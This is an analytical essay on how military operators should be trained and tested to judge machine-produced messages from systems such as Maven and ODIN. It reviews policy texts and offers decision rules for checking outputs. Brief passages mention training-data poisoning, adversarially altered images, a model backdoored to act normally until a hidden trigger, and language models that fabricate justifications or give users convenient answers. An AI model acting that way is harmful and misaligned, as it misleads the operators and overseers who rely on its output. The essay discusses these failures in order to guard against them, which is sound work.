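# Operator Competence and the Correction of Poor Machine-Assisted Decisions in Military Communication

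## How machine-produced messages enter military decisions

Armed forces depend on messages such as sightings, intercepted calls, supply returns, situation reports and orders. For most of military history, people wrote, sorted and passed on these messages, but software now does part of that work. It labels objects in drone video, condenses documents, drafts reports and ranks possible targets by priority. A machine-mediated message is a report, alert, translation, summary or recommendation that a machine produced, altered, ranked or routed before a person read it. The operator is anyone who acts on such a message, passes it on or approves it, from a junior analyst to a commanding general.

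Most of these messages come from decision-support systems, software that gives a person analysis or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Developers now train them on large bodies of data instead. This changes the operator's position, because rule-based software always gives the same output for the same input, whereas *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that systems that learn from data are more prone to fail in ways that no one could anticipate in testing.

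### The path of a message

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a digest of a Bloomberg report, describes an early example. In summer 2020, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps examined satellite images at a base in North Carolina. A program had scanned the same images and picked out a decommissioned tank as a target. The soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Their confirmation was the one human check between the program's target selection and the message to the launcher.

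The path is usually longer. Suppose a drone films a vehicle parked under trees in a village, and a listening post records a phone call about a delivery there. An image model classifies the vehicle as armoured, and a second program transcribes and translates the call. Both items go into a database, where software links them because the place and hour match. Ideally the database also keeps their provenance: where each piece of information came from, when, and what people or software did to it afterwards.

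The software then ranks the information. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how an officer in charge of a corps's artillery might receive a list of likely threats, their priority, and the units best able to engage them. The same kind of system can summarise the underlying reports, remove material the recipient is not cleared to see, and send the most important items first to a user on a weak link. Two headquarters may therefore read different versions of the same event.

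A staff officer checks the entry, which may come with a paragraph drafted by a language model, and takes it to the commander. The commander may see a single line, such as "armoured vehicle, high priority, rocket battery in range." Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that once a human approves, the US system automatically sends the target data and fire orders to the artillery units.

By the time a commander reads the summary, a machine has classified, translated, linked, ranked and summarised the information. If each of those five steps were right 97 times in 100, and their errors were independent, the whole chain would be right about 86 times in 100. Real errors are not independent, because a wrong label at the start affects every later step (the ICRC calls these "cascading errors"). People along the way also catch some mistakes. The calculation only illustrates why a commander cannot judge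 the summary by the quality of the last step.

Routine reporting up the chain of command is changing in the same way, and it involves far more people than targeting does. Marine units used to write narrative situation reports, which each higher headquarters merged into its own. The U.S. Marine Corps (2026) was due to replace these reports with an application called ODIN on 7 July 2026. Units supply structured data, and AI combines personnel, equipment and supply figures into one dashboard for commanders. The Corps expects this to save a great deal of staff time, which is plausible because the old method involved so much copying. It also calls ODIN its future "single source of truth". This should worry anyone who has to check a figure, because checking a message requires a source that does not share its possible errors.

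### Two systems in use

ODIN runs inside the Maven Smart System, the main American example of decision support. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, and Palantir is its main industry partner. A yellow box marks a possible target on a Maven screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Analysts remain responsible for validating the label. A user can then compare the aircraft or launchers that could strike the target by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen. The US command for the Middle East fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024 and has added many since.

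*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior Pentagon official's estimate that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Officials told the military press that the system processes about six million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). That is about sixty pages per user per day, so people cannot be reading most of the originals. At the conference Harper covered, the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. That is an average of about 340 targets a day.

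These figures measure speed and volume, not how many of the messages were right. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rate. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, is less sure. She told GZERO Media (2026) that language models raised the system's capacity from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, while the ability to cross-check is eroding. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also list less time spent on cross-checking among the risks. They want the military to adopt more of these systems, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

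Ukraine's Delta system combines tools for situational awareness, intelligence, planning and command. Work on it began in 2015, and Ukrainian forces received permission to use it in February 2023, according to *Україна та Німеччина домовилися про спільний розвиток системи DELTA* (news site h.ua, 2026). Soldiers enter much of its data themselves. In June 2026 they recorded more than 200,000 drone hits, an average of over 6,600 a day, according to *Щодня у систему DELTA додається понад 6600 уражень за допомогою дронів* (computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026). In November 2026 Germany signed a letter of intent to become the first foreign country with access. *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine's DELTA* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) specifies that Germany will not see Ukraine's combat data, so German operators will use the system without the wartime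 record that Ukrainian operators have built up in it.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Public argument about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) defines as weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. With a decision-support system, a person still has to choose. Bad advice causes harm when that person accepts it, so the operator's competence matters a great deal. These systems also support many decisions that do not involve firing a weapon, such as decisions about ammunition resupply or about whom to detain and for how long.

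Depending on its settings, the same machine can leave a decision to people or make the decision itself. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that operators of the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could switch them to engage incoming missiles automatically. A 2024 concept note by Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle for the UK government places decisions on a sliding scale from human-only to machine-only.

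Software can also leave people with little to decide. The ICRC argues that when it merges several steps that people used to take separately, the user's part may be reduced to approving or rejecting a finished plan, a "rubber stamp". Nadibaidze and colleagues go further and distrust the word "support", because it implies that the human benefits from the help. Wood and colleagues object instead that critics treat "AI" as one thing, when an objection to one system often doesn't apply to another. They are right about this, since a case against drones that fire on their own does little to settle how an intelligence officer should treat a doubtful translation.

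### Poor decisions and bad outcomes

A poor decision is one that a competent person should not have made with the information and time available, whatever its outcome. Disregarding the outcome is important because results reflect the quality of decisions less reliably in war than in most activities.

Suppose an officer must send a convoy over a bridge. The screen shows the route as clear of mines, but the entry is nine hours old and a drone is free to look again. The officer sends the drone, its pictures show nothing, and the convoy crosses safely. This is a sound decision with a good outcome. The decision would still be sound if an enemy team laid a mine just after the drone left and people died. A second officer ignores the age of the entry and leaves the drone idle. That decision is poor whether or not the convoy hits a mine. If it hits one, there will be an inquiry, but if it crosses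 safely, probably no one will ever look into the decision.

"Information available" includes whatever the person could have obtained in time by asking, but not what the software hid. If the screen had shown no date for the route entry, and the officer's training had given no reason to suspect that entries could be old, trusting the entry might not have been a poor decision. The fault would lie with whoever designed, bought or approved the display.

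### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst may follow wrong advice, for example by confirming a "rocket launcher" that is really a lorry carrying pipes. An analyst may also miss something the machine did not flag. If software marks only three of the four vehicles in an image, the analyst may stop looking after three, even though they would have found the fourth in an unmarked image. This second error is harder to discover afterwards because it leaves no false message. According to the ICRC, people are especially prone to overreliance when the output fits what they already expected.

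Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is good enough to follow. An officer who once forwarded a bad machine translation may afterwards wait for the human interpreter every time, and so get the information too late to use it. The same person can make both errors in one shift, for example by trusting the map too much and the translation software too little.

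A force should want calibrated reliance, which means following a machine's advice as much as its accuracy in current conditions warrants. Conditions matter because, as CSET notes in its guidance for commanders, AI systems tend to fail when the setting differs from their training data. An image model that does well over desert in summer may do badly over snow.

Human review improves on the machine only when the reviewer can tell which alerts are doubtful. Calibration therefore takes more than accepting the same percentage of alerts as are correct. Suppose 90 of 100 alerts are right. An operator who accepts 90 at random will, on average, accept 9 false alerts and reject 9 true ones, making 18 mistakes. Accepting all 100 would produce only 10. If all mistakes are equally serious, an operator who rejects alerts at random does worse than one who accepts every alert. To identify the doubtful alerts,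 the reviewer needs facts that the alert may not include, such as its age, its source, or the light in which a camera took the picture.

### How a message can fail

The simplest failure is false content, as when an image model mislabels a vehicle, a translation program gets a word wrong, or a language model adds a false detail. An enemy may also cause such errors deliberately. The UK government note describes attackers who insert false data into a training set, or who alter an image so that a classifier labels a weapon as a harmless object.

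Stale content is information that was once true but is now out of date. Older methods have a poor record of preventing it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that staff planning air strikes have worked from spreadsheets and slides that were almost impossible to keep current, and that commands held versions that did not match. They warn that such mix-ups risk harm to civilians or friendly troops. A shared live database should reduce these mix-ups, which is a real argument for the new systems. But it can also make old information look current, when a record that nobody has reviewed for years appears on the same map as video from a minute ago.

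A message may also lose its caveats. For example, an analyst writes "possibly a command post, one source, not confirmed", a summary shortens this to "command post", and every later reader works from the shortened version. People have always dropped caveats from each other's reports, but ODIN-style structured reporting makes the loss more systematic, because a doubt stays in the message only if the form has a field for it and somebody fills it in.

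False confidence differs in that the doubt was never expressed. Suppose a screen shows "85% enemy battle tank". The number is accurate if about 85 of every 100 objects with that score turn out to be tanks. If only 60 do, the message misleads even when the label is correct. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco caution that classifiers can report wrong labels with high confidence. Language models can do the same in prose, and a fluent reason is harder to dismiss than a bare number. CSET warns that these models may present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

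Finally, someone may correct an error without the correction reaching everyone who has the original. If an analyst changes "command post" to "clinic" in the database, a slide exported that morning and a copy at an allied headquarters will still read "command post". Staff can recall those copies only if they know who received them, which is one practical use of provenance. After-action reports are too slow to replace a recall. The U.S. Marine Corps order *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) gives active units 30 days after an operation to submit these reports, so they can inform the next operation but come too late for a strike planned for the same afternoon.

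Before a force trusts operators with machine-produced messages, it must decide what they need to be able to do. This is urgent because the systems are arriving quickly. In 2026, the leader of Maven training at a U.S. Army command centre said units were receiving the system so fast that instructors had to deliver training as quickly as possible. The force must also decide how to catch the errors that competent operators still miss, including those that happened to do no harm, and who answers for a poor decision when a dozen people and several programs handled the message. The ICRC holds that responsibility stays with individuals and their commanders and cannot pass to a machine. Walker and Smeddle, writing for the UK government, said it was unclear who takes responsibility for an AI model's errors.

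## What written rules require of operators

Written rules on military AI largely agree that an operator should understand what the system can do, where it tends to fail, and how easily people come to trust it too much. They are much weaker on how a force would check whether a particular sergeant or colonel understands this. A competence standard must cover both, because it is a stated level of knowledge and tested performance that a person must reach before taking on a task.

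### International texts

The broadest commitment is the US-developed *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, unveiled at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. It is not legally binding. By 1 November that year, 32 states had endorsed it, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a commentary from the US military academy at West Point. Under measure G, states should train the people who "use or approve the use" of military AI to understand a system's capabilities and limitations well enough to make sound judgements in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

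The words "or approve" in the Declaration cover the commander who signs off a strike as well as the analyst who accepted the label. The Declaration also applies to a wide range of systems, including decision-support systems and even payroll and recruitment software, according to JBSA, the website of a US military base in San Antonio. But it has no test of whether someone understands a system "sufficiently", and it lets each government decide what information about its own progress is "appropriate" to release.

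The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons produced more detailed wording for a much narrower group of people. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025 from the expert group that runs the talks, says that states "should" train personnel to understand the weapons' capabilities and limitations in the circumstances where they expect to use them, and should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

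The draft covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, so it does not apply to an analyst who confirms a yellow box on a Maven screen. The clause on automation bias can help the person who decides whether to launch one of these weapons, but not the far larger number of people who work from machine-ranked lists. Under the draft, states "must" ensure individual accountability for the use of these weapons but only "should" provide the training. A government could therefore meet every mandatory requirement and still punish a soldier for misusing a weapon that nobody had taught the soldier to use.

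The wording on understanding may have become weaker in 2026. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, records the chair's account of a late change to one paragraph. The chair told delegates that "an understanding is difficult to ensure", so the new text would ensure that "it can be understood". The paragraph appears to be based on the December clause on capabilities and limitations. If it is, a state could satisfy the new wording with a clear manual and a well-designed screen, even if nobody reads the manual. The chair is right that no course can guarantee understanding, but a force can test people and keep those who fail from doing the task.

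The chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus the next day, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do with the result. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that they agreed to keep working on an "instrument" until 2028, without specifying that it should be legally binding. Russia had blocked formal negotiations all week. Operators will therefore not get a binding international training rule from these talks before 2028, and perhaps not then.

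### National and European texts

Britain has gone further for its own staff with the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, which applies to all defence projects that include AI, from combat systems to office software. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice.

The ministry's section on training content is the best in any of these texts. It covers both users and the people who decide whether to use a system. They need to understand how the system behaves, how well it performs and where its limits lie, so that they can "calibrate their trust" under different conditions. This is very close to calibrated reliance. The ministry also wants training to include unusual cases that strain the team and force it to return to older methods. A headquarters could do this by cutting off the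 translation software halfway through an exercise, or by showing pictures of a snow-covered valley to an image model trained on desert scenes.

Organisations "must" train and supervise all staff until they have acquired "sufficient competence". Those that lack the expertise to do this must bring in outsiders to supervise. But nobody has defined "sufficient". The ministry acknowledged that it had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role when it published the directive. It explained that competence depends on context and that most of the roles already exist, so organisations should reassess what each role now demands. This is reasonable up to a point, because one profile could hardly suit both a supply clerk and an artillery officer. But two units with the same software and the same job can therefore set different standards or none at all.

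Under JSP 936, a relevant expert should also make additional checks on the output when AI supports important or risky decisions. Because the directive uses "should", a busy headquarters can skip these checks without breaking a compulsory rule. The ministry planned to review the directive at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version was due by November 2026.

The main American text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. It binds the department and requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It does not cover decision-support systems, an omission that has drawn criticism.

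*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), from the EU's European Defence Agency, includes a case study of a drone operator whose battalion faces an attack by armoured personnel carriers. Her drone has a mode that lets it finish an attack on its own if jamming cuts the signal. The mode cannot tell friend from foe because both sides use similar vehicles, so she makes sure it is off while flying over her own troops. Near the enemy, she switches it on because a colleague has just lost the signal during a manual attack, although dust and speed may confuse the software. She confirms the attack after her teammate tells her the vehicles are still at a distance from friendly forces. The picture cuts out, and a second drone shows that the attack succeeded.

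The agency uses this to list what such an operator needs to know. She must know when the autonomous mode is appropriate, which conditions degrade it, and whether a drone that loses its target will look for it again or pick another. These requirements are far more useful than a general duty to understand "limitations", because an instructor could test students on each one. The agency also points out that new software versions may behave differently, so operators need training to adjust their expectations. The annex is not binding, and the hit it describes does not prove that the operator chose well. The agency notes that she had "little time to reflect" before the next flight.

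Forces can also borrow from civilian practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation. Under item MAP 3.4, an organisation should define, assess and document how it makes operators proficient, along with any relevant technical standards and certifications. This is a sensible start, but an organisation could meet it by assessing its training process without examining any operators.

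| Text | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | Competence it names | Pass mark, test and retest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Political Declaration* (2023) | No, it is a political commitment | People who use military AI or approve its use, including decision support | Understanding capabilities and limitations, judging in context, resisting automation bias | None |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 draft | No | Operators and commanders of lethal autonomous weapons | Understanding the guidance and the weapon's capabilities and limitations | None |
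| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, inside the Pentagon | People who work with autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Human judgement over the use of force | None for users of decision support |
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 (2024) | Yes, inside the ministry, where it uses "must" | All staff who work with AI | Understanding behaviour, performance and limits, calibrating trust, falling back on older methods | No set profiles; training and supervision until competence is "sufficient" |
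| EDA annex (2025) | No, it is a case study | Operator of an armed drone with an autonomous mode | When to use the mode, what happens if it loses the target, how new versions differ | None in its passage on training |
| NIST framework, MAP 3.4 (2023) | No, it is voluntary | Any organisation that uses AI | Proficiency with the system's performance and trustworthiness | Each organisation sets its own |

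### The gap in the American directive

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the Pentagon's policy on lethal autonomy has a serious gap. The policy, Directive 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. In their view, policymakers have given such software little attention because they assume it preserves human judgement as long as a person makes the final choice.

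They reject that assumption for two reasons. The software produces recommendations faster than people under time pressure can independently verify them. It also determines what people see, so it shapes their decision before they start to think about it. In one of their examples, an analyst learns that a target is about to move and asks for strike options that use only aircraft already nearby. The system offers one, reports that the available bomb has a larger blast radius, and updates its estimate of the harm to civilians. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer then weigh the option. All three could reason well and still approve a bad strike, because they are relying on the same estimate.

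Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive. A named individual would be accountable for each engagement in which AI proposed the target or recommended lethal force, and operators would carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting process. They also want operators, the commanders who rely on the output, and the technicians who maintain the system to be trained on how these systems fail.

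The review requirement would take more staff time than it may seem. Suppose the process has three stages and a careful review takes ten minutes at each. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the 2026 campaign against Iran, so reviewing those would take 170 hours of work a day, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. A large command could staff that. But Katrina Manson put Maven's capacity at 5,000 targets a day, and reviewing that many would take more than 300 people. In practice the rule would limit how many targets a headquarters could process. That may be a good reason to have it, but its supporters should admit how much work it requires.

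The memo's list of failures shows that training also has limits. Operators can learn that a system may give users the answers they want, such as low estimates of civilian harm, and can treat a conveniently low estimate with suspicion. But no course will enable an operator to spot a model that an enemy has altered to behave normally until a hidden trigger appears. Only testing and security work on the system itself can address that kind of tampering.

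A defender of the directive could argue that decision support does not belong in a weapons policy, because the term includes software that schedules lorries, which rules suited to missiles would overburden. The Pentagon also has trouble with the terms it already uses. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called in July for an update on the ground that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The defender's argument works against extending the directive to all decision support, and Wood and colleagues' complaint about treating "AI" as one thing supports it, but it does not work against a rule limited to systems that propose targets or recommend lethal force, as in Rosen and Anderson-Samways' accountability proposal.

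People who use decision support remain subject to the law of armed conflict and to their commanders' orders, and the Declaration, which the United States wrote, also covers them. These rules don't establish what a Maven user has to know, though one could argue that they leave no real gap. The American promise to train such people is political, and the binding directive covers only weapons.

Congress has so far concentrated on the machines. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team that will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. A model can pass such an assessment and still mislead a person who does not know when to doubt it. In April, *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urged Congress to set a legal minimum of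 human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. ARI warns that automation bias is strongest in the same conditions that make autonomy useful. This is a good reason for any such law to require competence too, since a person who approves everything could satisfy a rule that required only human involvement.

### Examinations and task standards

CSET comes closest to proposing a real competence standard. It recommends thorough training for every operator of a decision-support system, and examinations leading to official qualifications for those involved in lethal operations, with the content suited to each person's role. Units would also go through continuous certification cycles and share performance figures with data scientists and test experts. Each unit would have a "responsible AI officer" whose duties would include handling error reports.

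Certifying the unit as well as the individual makes sense because people change posts, and a headquarters full of qualified analysts can still have no agreed way to pass on doubts. Restricting examinations to lethal roles is harder to defend. An officer who sends a convoy across a bridge based on a nine-hour-old report has no lethal role, yet the decision can kill everyone in the first truck. It would be better to choose which roles require an examination by how much harm a wrong decision could do.

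The European Defence Agency's point about new software versions suggests retesting operators after any update that changes how the system behaves, with a calendar date as a backstop. A fixed annual test is easy to administer, but an operator who qualified in January may be using a quite different version by March. Retesting after updates would also give forces a reason to keep track of which ones matter.

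A pass-or-fail standard for Maven might look like USAREUR-AF's *Training and Evaluation Outlines* (2026). It bears the name of the US Army's command for Europe and Africa, but it is an unofficial draft, marked as not for operational use, and has no authority as an Army standard. It follows the Army's usual form, in which each outline gives a task, the conditions, the standard and the steps that an evaluator marks "go" or "no-go". Failing a step marked "critical" fails the task.

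Some of the tasks have clear right answers. In one, the trainee gets a table of situation reports and a list of 15 units, and has five minutes to identify which units failed to report in the past week. The trainee gets a "no-go" on that step for overlooking a unit that didn't report or naming one that did. In another, the trainee changes the status of a record and must then check that the change went through. Saying "it worked" without checking counts as a failure on that step.

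The draft holds trainees to a looser standard for judging AI output than for reading a table. The trainee sends a question to an AI tool and has five minutes to declare whether the answer is "reasonable or suspect". The one critical step is to state that a human must verify such output. The trainee should also name at least one limitation, such as the tool's tendency to make things up. None of the five scored steps depends on whether the trainee's verdict was correct, so someone could call a false answer reasonable, state that a human must verify it, and pass. Misjudging the output is the error that would matter most in a targeting cell. An evaluator could test for this error by choosing questions for which the tool's answers are already known to be right or wrong, and scoring the verdict.

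### Competence beyond the machine

These standards all concern one person and one system, which Bakx argues is too narrow in *System Literacy* (2026). Bakx, a Dutch lieutenant colonel and former helicopter pilot with a doctorate in the safety of military systems, works at the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited body in Germany. The essay is non-binding advice, but NATO may produce a firmer standard. In 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence reported that a NATO board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI.

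Bakx's case starts from the premise that people are still part of the process, but software has changed when they can affect the result. They can do so early, by choosing the data, setting up a sensor or writing the rules for an alert, or late, by interpreting the output, overriding it or recovering from a mistake. An operator who knows only the screen in front of them will miss the early opportunities.

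The operator therefore also needs to understand the organisation around the machine, including its procedures, staffing, incentives and workarounds. Bakx calls this wider competence "system literacy". For example, a supply officer who reads fuel figures on a dashboard like ODIN may know exactly how the software adds them up. But if one battalion is short of clerks and re-enters last week's figure whenever the deadline is tight, an officer who doesn't know this will still send the fuel to the wrong place.

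Bakx would add subjects to military training, including how AI systems learn and fail, how to question an output under uncertainty, and how to notice when trust has become too high or too low. As well as classroom teaching, people would need exposure to real working conditions, with ambiguity, time pressure and systems that do not behave as designed.

I think the diagnosis is right, but "system literacy" is too broad to examine as a whole. A force that makes operators responsible for understanding every pressure in the organisation could also end up blaming them for understaffing that only a general could fix. An examiner could still test parts of system literacy by asking who entered a figure, how old it is, whom to call about it, and which other headquarters hold a copy. An operator who can answer those questions knows a good deal about the organisation.

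### Whether units comply

None of these documents shows what happens in a unit. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges this, describing JSP 936 as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet meet its requirements should understand the risk and plan how to comply, so even a "must" may describe a practice that is not yet in place. JSP 936 also requires the board of each major defence organisation to give a senior ministry official a yearly statement of ethical assurance on AI, backed by evidence that auditors can examine. That statement could cover operator training in detail or only briefly.

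Course records would help only a little because they show attendance, which is weak evidence when instructors have to teach as quickly as possible, as they do for Maven. To judge whether the Pentagon was keeping the promise in the Declaration, an outsider would need to know how many of Maven's more than 100,000 users had taken a test, how many had failed, and whether those who failed kept their access.

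## When a message should be checked, and how to test an operator's judgement

Assessors must decide what the right answer was before they can fairly pass or fail an operator. An operator who receives a machine-mediated message can act on it or check it first, and decision theory shows when the check is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the message is right, L the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, and c the loss from making the check, including any delay. L and c must be in the same unit.

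An operator who acts without checking expects to lose (1 − p) × L. One who checks always pays c, and still suffers the loss if the message is wrong and the check misses the error. That comes to c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Comparing the two gives the rule to check when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

The left side is the loss that the check can be expected to prevent.

Suppose a dashboard shows that a battalion has fuel for two days, and such figures are right 95% of the time. Acting on a wrong figure would lead to an emergency delivery that takes 1,000 minutes of other people's work. A call to the battalion takes 10 minutes and would expose a wrong figure only 80% of the time, because the clerk who answers may be reading from an old sheet. (These values, like those in the later worked examples, are illustrative.) On average, the call saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40 minutes of work and takes 10, so the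 officer should make it.

If a wrong figure would waste only 200 minutes, the call would save 8 minutes on average and not be worth making; the break-even point is 250 minutes. If the line is jammed and the fuel trucks must wait an hour for a reply, c rises to about 60 and the officer should send them without checking. But if a wrong message would lead the trucks into an ambush, L might be 100,000, and even a wait of several hours would be justified.

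### Where the numbers come from

Few operators will do this calculation on a night shift, but their headquarters can do it in advance for each type of message and issue a plain instruction, such as "call if the fuel figure is more than six hours old".

The machine can help to estimate p, but it cannot determine L, because L depends on what the commander is trying to achieve and what harm is acceptable. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, make this distinction between prediction, which machines have made easier, and judgement, by which they mean deciding what each outcome is worth. The value of p can also change. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. An operator who kept using the old value of p would have checked too little.

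Underestimating a machine's error rate, p, does more harm than overestimating it. In the model of checking in Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a worker who underestimates the rate tenfold loses almost five times as much as one who overestimates it tenfold, provided that errors are common enough for both to do some checking. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer that compared drafts with company filings. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. The experiment had no human participants, so it shows only that the predicted mechanism can occur.

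L can also differ between the operator and the force. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive a fuller version of the rule, which also counts the work of redoing a task after a check exposes an error. They show that workers who rationally weigh their own effort and losses can check less than their institution needs. In the fuel example, a clerk for whom a wrong figure means only an awkward conversation may put L at 200 and skip the call, although the force stands to lose 1,000. Telling the clerk to be more careful does not change that calculation.

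*The Checking Problem* (2026), about AI in regulated firms, argues that buyers should ask whether they can trace a system's citations, because this largely determines how much work a review takes. Linking each map entry to the original report would similarly reduce the work of checking for a staff officer.

The harm from waiting is hardest to estimate. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites General Colin Powell's rule that a commander needs at least 40% of the information to decide, but that decisions made after gathering 70% tend to come too late. The rule is a useful warning against endless checking, but no one can calculate what percentage of the information they have without knowing the total.

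### What the rule leaves out

The simple rule assumes that a check never rejects a true message. Suppose it rejects 10% of true messages, and ignoring a true message causes a loss of 400. Since 95% of messages are true, these mistakes add an average loss of 0.95 × 0.1 × 400 = 38 per message, which brings the total loss from checking to 48. The check still prevents a loss of 40, so the officer would do better not to make it. When most messages are true, even a fairly small tendency to reject them can cancel the benefit of catching the false ones.

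Operators can also reject a message without checking it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives two thresholds by assigning a loss to accepting a false message and to rejecting a true one. If those losses are 1,000 and 400, and a check always finds the truth but adds a loss of 10, an operator should accept any message more than 99% likely to be right, reject any less than 2.5% likely, and check the rest. The range worth checking is narrower when the check is less reliable or adds a greater loss.

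Where several checks are available, the operator should compare each with the one just below it in cost. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) states that a stronger check is justified only if the extra errors it catches are worth its extra cost. Suppose a drone flight would raise d from 0.8 to 0.95 but cost 20, while a phone call costs 10. The flight would prevent a further loss of 7.5 at an extra cost of 10, so the officer should choose the call.

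Finally, a single L measures lost working time and civilian deaths on the same scale. This is acceptable for a supply section, but in a strike, the law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, even when the product on the left side of the rule is low.

### When a second reviewer helps

Commanders who distrust a process often add a second reviewer. If each reviewer catches 80% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss an error only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If both consult the same stale record, the second may miss every error the first missed, and the pair will then miss 20%, the same as one reviewer. Stale records were involved in the strike that killed 168 schoolgirls in Minab. US personnel had ignored warnings about old database entries before the strike, according to a CNN report relayed by Σγούρδου (2026) in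 HuffPost Greece.

Most pairs of reviewers fall between these extremes. The best measurements come from studies of AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A panel of n members whose errors have an average correlation of r is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent votes, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. Human annotators' errors were also correlated, but less strongly. Adding members to such a panel helps little. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

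If their errors correlate at 0.39, two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would together miss about 10%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. This difference can decide whether the second reviewer is worth having. In the fuel example with L raised to 2,000, a second reviewer costs 10. An independent one prevents a further loss of 16, but one whose errors correlate at 0.39 with the first reviewer's prevents slightly less than 10.

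Sharing a machine does not always make people's errors more alike. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, asked 336 medical trainees to classify lung scans and then simulated three-person majority votes. The votes were 2 to 6 percentage points less accurate than they would have been if the trainees' errors had been independent. The gap was smallest among trainees who had AI help while reading the scans and largest among those who had it only during training. The AI was much more accurate than an unaided trainee, and a worse one might have had the opposite effect.

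Correlated errors can also stay hidden until conditions change. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a checker that errs 2% of the time in ordinary cases but may fail along with the workers it checks when something affects them all. If that happens in one case in ten and the checker is then always wrong, its overall error rate is about 12%. A unit that had tested the checker only in ordinary conditions would expect an error rate of 2%. For the same reason, a headquarters should ask what a second reviewer will look at before asking how experienced they are, because a new soldier with a fresh drone picture may add more than a veteran who rereads the database.

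### How much time each message gets

Twenty reviewers on ten-hour shifts have 12,000 minutes between them. If 1,000 recommendations arrive in that time, the reviewers can spend an average of 12 minutes on each, with nothing set aside for meals or handovers. If two people must review every recommendation separately, each person has an average of six minutes per recommendation.

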